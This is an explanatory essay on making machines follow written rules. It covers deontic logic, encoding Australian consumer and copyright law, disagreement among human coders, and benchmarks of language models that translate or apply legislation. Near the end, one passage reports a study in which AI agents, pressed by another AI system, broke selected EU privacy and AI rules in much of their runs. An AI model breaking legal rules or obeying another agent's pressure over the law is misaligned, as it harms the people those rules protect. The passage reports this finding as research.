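Small simulations are good for exposing faults. In one, a merchant stays with the bandits, which shows that rewarding compliance can fail, and the rewards would add up the same way in a more realistic world. A law that is ambiguous for one cube on nine cells is also unlikely to become clearer for a car in traffic.

Successful tests are weaker evidence than failed ones. If Pac-Man is forbidden to eat ghosts and eats none in 100 games, the rate of violations could still be as high as about three per 100 games, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable in a game, but if cars broke the overtaking rule at that rate, a fleet that overtook a million times a day would commit about 30,000 violations a day.

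Most of these tests also give the system accurate facts about its surroundings. Pac-Man's supervisor receives the exact position of every ghost, and the merchant's squares carry labels such as "dangerous". The Legislated Planner had to estimate positions from images, and this alone reduced the share of lawful runs by 28 percentage points, even though the researchers had made the task easier by locking the cube's rotation and having the simulator change the sign according to the cube's true position. Tests with perfect facts therefore probably overstate how often machines that rely on cameras would follow the rules.

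Speed depends more on the rest of the system than on the logic. In the Legislated Planner, a legal verdict took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning each push took 12.5 seconds. The reasoner might be fast enough for a car, at least with a rulebook this small, but the planner would not be.

These tests don't show how much the deontic logic itself contributed, because the main comparisons were with agents that had no rules. A programmer could enforce the vegan rule with one line of ordinary code that blocks any move towards an edible ghost within reach. Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that Pac-Man offers little scope for meaningful norms. The Legislated Planner gives more reason to use deontic logic, because its rules include an exception, a conflict and a repair duty, but a short list of "if… then" statements could handle those too. The logic should be most useful when a rulebook is too large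 for anyone to foresee every combination of exceptions and breaches. To test that, researchers would have to give the same large rulebook to a deontic reasoner and to a team writing ordinary code, then compare their errors after the rulebook had been amended several times.

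## Can written rules be turned into correct formulas?

Before a deontic reasoner can apply a large rulebook, somebody has to translate it into formulas, and a prover will draw conclusions from a wrong translation just as it would from a correct one. Australia's "robodebt" system shows how much a mistake can cost. It automatically matched welfare records and demanded money back from people it flagged as overpaid. Legal errors in the program produced hundreds of thousands of false debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion, as Witt, Huggins and colleagues recount in *Encoding legislation* (2023).

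### May the company close the complaint?

Under a clause of Australia's consumer code for telecoms, a company may close a complaint only if the customer consents or the company has complied with one of three other clauses. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, discuss several ways to encode it. Two of them, slightly simplified, are below. The last line of encoding A, which ranks its rules, is not in their version but makes the exceptions work:

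**Encoding A**
- complaint ⇒F close
- complaint, consent ⇒P close
- complaint, other clause met ⇒P close
- both permissions outrank the ban

**Encoding B**
- complaint, ¬consent, ¬other clause met ⇒F close
- consent ⇒P close
- other clause met ⇒P close

A forbids closing any complaint and then lists exceptions. B forbids closing a complaint when there is no consent and no other clause has been met. Both are fair readings of "only with consent", and they agree whenever the file is complete. Suppose, however, that the company writes to a customer who never replies, and nobody records anything about consent:

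| What the file shows | Encoding A | Encoding B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the customer agreed | may close | may close |
| the customer refused, and no other clause is met | must not close | must not close |
| nothing about consent, and no other clause is met | must not close | no ban |

In defeasible deontic logic, the ban in B applies only if the prover can establish that the customer did not consent, and an empty field doesn't establish that. A program using B could therefore close the complaints of everyone who didn't answer. Horner and colleagues object to B's long list of conditions only because it is unnecessary, but the list also changes whether the ban applies.

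The result also depends on the software. In Prolog, a common logic programming language, the usual "not" means "cannot be proved", so the same three lines of B would forbid closing the silent customer's complaint, as A does.

Even two versions of defeasible deontic logic can differ in this way. In the 2012 version, a person with no record of lending owes the penalty for unlicensed lending. The version in *Explainability by design* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025) activates a penalty only on evidence of a breach, so that person owes nothing. The drawback of the 2025 version is that a creditor must enter "not paid" as a fact before a late fee falls due.

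### Where encoders go different ways

Ordinary sentences don't show how much of a rule an "if" or an "unless" applies to. Another clause of the telecoms code bars companies that are not subject to the Privacy Act from disclosing personal information about a complaint, unless the customer consents or disclosure is required to manage the complaint with the industry's ombudsman. The encoding that Horner and colleagues use as a model answer attaches the condition "not subject to the Privacy Act" to the ban but not to the exceptions. It therefore requires a company that is subject to the Act, and so outside the clause, to disclose information whenever the ombudsman asks. It is also debatable whether the exception should create a duty for any company, since it may only lift the ban.

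Terms such as "reasonable" cause a different problem. Under Australian copyright law, whether someone has authorised an infringement depends partly on whether they took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. A coder can write "took reasonable steps" as a yes-or-no statement, but a person still has to decide whether it is true. Witt and colleagues had their coders mark such terms with an asterisk, which warns users that they must make this decision themselves. If a programmer replaces the term with a number, the programmer makes the decision instead, as with the robot arm's four readings of "in the centre cell".

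Coders also leave out what seems too obvious to write down. Cristani and colleagues give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder may assume that somebody in a wheelchair does not run, and so never enter this as a rule. The program then can't derive that the ban doesn't concern that person.

Cross-references can make a correct rule useless. If a program contains the statement "clause (c) has been met" but no rule that makes it true, a company that complies with clause (c) still can't close the complaint. Some references are hard even for people to follow. One provision of the Copyright Act refers to "the first-mentioned work", and the coder has to look back to find that this means a literary, dramatic or musical work.

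### Three coders and a copyright act

Witt and colleagues measured how much people disagree when they encode legislation. Three legally trained research assistants independently translated parts of the Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. They had no contact in the first week. They then met for two hours to agree on a list of basic terms, and encoded a new set of sections in the second week. The researchers compared the assistants' files both before and after tidying them, for example by making tenses and spelling uniform.

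| | Terms in common | Rules in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| week 1, tidied | 40% | 17% |
| week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| week 2, tidied | 85% | 39% |

The agreed vocabulary seems to have helped a great deal, but its effect is hard to isolate because the sections also changed, and three people are a small sample. Even with most of their terms in common and the spelling cleaned up, the coders wrote different rules more than half the time.

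Some of those differences are harmless. One coder may write "if A or B, then C" where another writes two rules, one for A and one for B. The comparison counts these as different, though they always give the same answer. Other differences can change the answer, even though they look harmless. One section gives copyright owners an exclusive right over commercial rental of certain works "other than a computer program". One coder put "not a computer program" among the conditions, while another wrote a general rule with an exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound. But if nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, only the rule with the exception yields the right. This is the same problem as in the silent customer example.

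The coders even disagreed about whether a section on fair dealing imposed an obligation. The section lists matters to which "regard shall be had". Two coders marked each matter as obligatory, and the third left out the obligation operator.

Identifying the parts of a rule should be easier than encoding it. In *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), law students marked up 200 provisions after more than ten rounds of training. Three students independently labelled each obligation, and another three labelled exceptions and the two halves of "if… then" statements. The table gives their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By convention, 0.80 counts as reliable.

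| What they marked | At first | After learning where they disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| the "if" part | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| the "then" part | 0.59 | 0.57 |

A second look reduced disagreement about exceptions, which are easy to overlook, but not about the "then" parts, so carelessness probably wasn't the main reason for disagreement there.

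All this makes it hard to define a correct encoding. In Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means, and they do so only for disputes that reach them. Most clauses have no such ruling, so a translation's measured accuracy is its agreement with the people who wrote the reference encoding.

### Handing the job to a language model

Experienced coders are said to manage only four or five pages a day, which is a clear reason to automate the work. Horner and colleagues had eight language models from OpenAI and DeepSeek encode the part of the telecoms code on handling complaints, divided into 22 short passages. The prompt included instructions and three solved examples. The researchers used an expert encoding with 52 rules as the answer key. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 44 other passages from the same code.

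| Model | Rules written | Conclusion matches the key | Conclusion and conditions match | Share of the key's 52 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 57 | 44 | 36 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 42 | 32 | 62% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 45 | 41 | 36 | 69% |

The fine-tuned model found as many of the expert's rules as o3 and wrote fewer rules that matched none of the expert's, though other training runs of the model did worse. In this comparison, every model correctly distinguished obligations, permissions and prohibitions. The models had more trouble with conditions, and some used "and" where the code used "or".

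Scoring each rule separately misses some of the worst faults, which are in how the rules connect. The expert used one term, `resolvable15Days`, wherever the code refers to whether the company can resolve a complaint within 15 days. The models used a new name in each passage, such as `resolveIn15Days` or `cannotResolveIn15Days`. A fact entered under one name will not activate a rule that uses another, even though each rule may look fine by itself. When the researchers supplied a list of earlier terms, the models reused them more, but often where they didn't belong. The models also created statements for "clause (c) has been met" and never connected them to clause (c).

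The study left out the ranking of rules, which matters for the complaints clause. Without a ranking, the ban and the permission in encoding A block each other when the customer consents, so a program that needs explicit permission could never close a complaint.

The score can also be too harsh. One clause requires the company to explain its priorities to customers who are unhappy with the timetable or who want their complaint treated as urgent. The expert's formula covers only the unhappy customers, so models that also included the urgent requests lost marks. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well translate better, but even a perfect translation would lose marks when compared with the expert's formula.

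Some newer methods add intermediate steps that people can inspect. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) has a model identify who does what in a traffic rule, and under which conditions. The model then describes the whole scene in plain language, including what the rule leaves unstated, before translating it into logic and then Prolog. The description could catch implicit exceptions, but it could also add a condition that the lawmakers never intended. A lawyer can spot such an addition more easily in a plain sentence than in code. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) combines AI agents with human checking to formalize European data-protection law.

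### Does "must" always express a duty?

"You must take an umbrella" is usually advice, so it is a mistake to translate it as an obligation. Park, Lee and Choi (2025) show in *Deontological Keyword Bias* that language models are prone to this mistake. They took sentences about duties and sentences about everyday life, and added words such as "must" or "should" to some of them. People and GPT-4o then rated how clearly each sentence expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5.

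| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| everyday life, no such word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| everyday life, with the word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| duties, no such word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| duties, with the word | 4.17 | 4.95 |

The added word affected people's ratings too, but it almost entirely determined the model's. In a separate yes-or-no test, GPT-4o found an obligation in 2% of the everyday sentences without such a word and 98% of those with one. Across the models tested, "must" had the strongest effect on everyday sentences and "have to" the weakest.

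The main prompt asked whether a sentence "is deontic", and a linguist might reasonably answer yes for any sentence with "must", which would explain part of the result. But the effect persisted when the researchers asked directly about obligation. They report that combining solved examples with step-by-step reasoning reduces the effect.

The table's third row may matter more for translating laws. GPT-4o detected almost no obligations in sentences about duties when the signal word was missing, and many rules lack one, such as "the fee is payable within seven days". The telecoms code in Horner and colleagues' comparison introduces its duties with "must", so the perfect labels there are less reassuring.

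*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando et al., 2025) tested inferences instead of single sentences. On 640 problems about obligation and permission, GPT-4o answered 84% correctly from instructions alone and 97% after seeing one solved example of each pattern. Without examples, it answered 94% correctly when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72% when they contradicted it. This is a drawback for legal work, because the rules that need careful checking are often surprising.

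Models also had trouble with arguments such as "First-year students must submit assignments, and Mia is not a first-year student, so she need not submit assignments." The conclusion doesn't follow, because another rule may require her to. A compliance program that reasoned this way would drop a duty whenever one reason for it didn't apply, even if another did.

Some of the apparent errors come from the test. Most models did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", which SDL guarantees through axiom D. For example, given that you must look after your health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that you "can choose to" do so. This was correct, because "can choose to" means that the act is optional, and SDL's P does not. The answer key also treats Ross's inference, from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie", as invalid. Models tended to accept this inference, which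 is valid in SDL, so a model that followed SDL perfectly would be marked wrong on it.

Recognising a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it either. In its own report on tests from 2026, the research foundation Aithos put average compliance with selected EU privacy and AI rules at between 7% and 54% for twelve models acting as agents. Nobody had told the models to follow the law, and another AI system pressed them to break it.

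### Answering in text or writing a program

A language model can answer a question about a rule and a case directly, or it can translate both into a program and have a solver compute the answer. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods on 6,232 questions about American taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. The programs are written in Prolog, which has no obligation operator, so "deontic" in the title describes the subject matter rather than the logic.

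The table shows results on small sets of especially hard questions for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest general-purpose models tested from OpenAI and Anthropic. The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The other rows give a score out of 100 that weighs "yes" and "no" cases equally. The models saw solved examples before writing programs, but not before answering in text.

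| Question | GPT-5.2, text | GPT-5.2, program | Claude, text | Claude, program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much is the baggage fee? | 30 | 78 | 6 | 86 |
| How much tax is due? | 21 | 17 | 41 | 22 |
| Is this claim about tax correct? | 26 | 24 | 70 | 29 |
| Does housing law provide this? | 17 | 41 | 32 | 43 |
| Does the immigration appeal succeed? | 58 | 38 | 7 | 63 |

Neither method is better overall. Many scores have a margin of error of 15 points or more, so only the large gaps are informative. The largest gap, for baggage fees, comes more from the examples than from the solver. Without examples, GPT-5.2 got only 3% of the fees right with programs and Claude got 6%, no better than with text. Housing law gives better evidence for programs, which scored higher than text for both models even without examples. Claude's score of 7 for immigration appeals is far below what guessing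 would get, perhaps because the scorer could not read many of its answers and counted them as wrong.

The choice of questions may also favour programs. When Dou and colleagues built the benchmark, they discarded any question for which a model failed twice to write a program that gave the right answer. Rules that are very hard to put into Prolog may therefore be missing.

They also looked at hard questions on which GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed in every attempt to write a program. In housing law, over 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was a wrong fact about the case, such as the person's filing status. For baggage fees, it was an arithmetic error or a wrong threshold, which a solver can't correct if the mistake is in the program. Ordinary programming bugs were rare except in immigration cases. Models in use a year later are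 much stronger, so these results are a better guide to the kinds of errors that occur in translation than to their current frequency.

Writing a program has two advantages that the scores don't measure. If the program fails to run, the user knows something is wrong, whereas a wrong answer in fluent text gives no warning. A lawyer can also read the program, correct one line and rerun it on every earlier case.

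Cristani and colleagues recommend that the coder test an encoding by deciding some sample cases by hand, running them through the program, and reviewing every case where the two verdicts differ. The choice of cases matters because a tester who tried only complete files for the complaints clause would never discover that encodings A and B disagree. A company could instead commission two independent translations, from people or models, and have a solver search for a case where they give different verdicts. For the complaints clause, the solver would find the case of the customer who never replied, and a lawyer could then decide what the clause requires.
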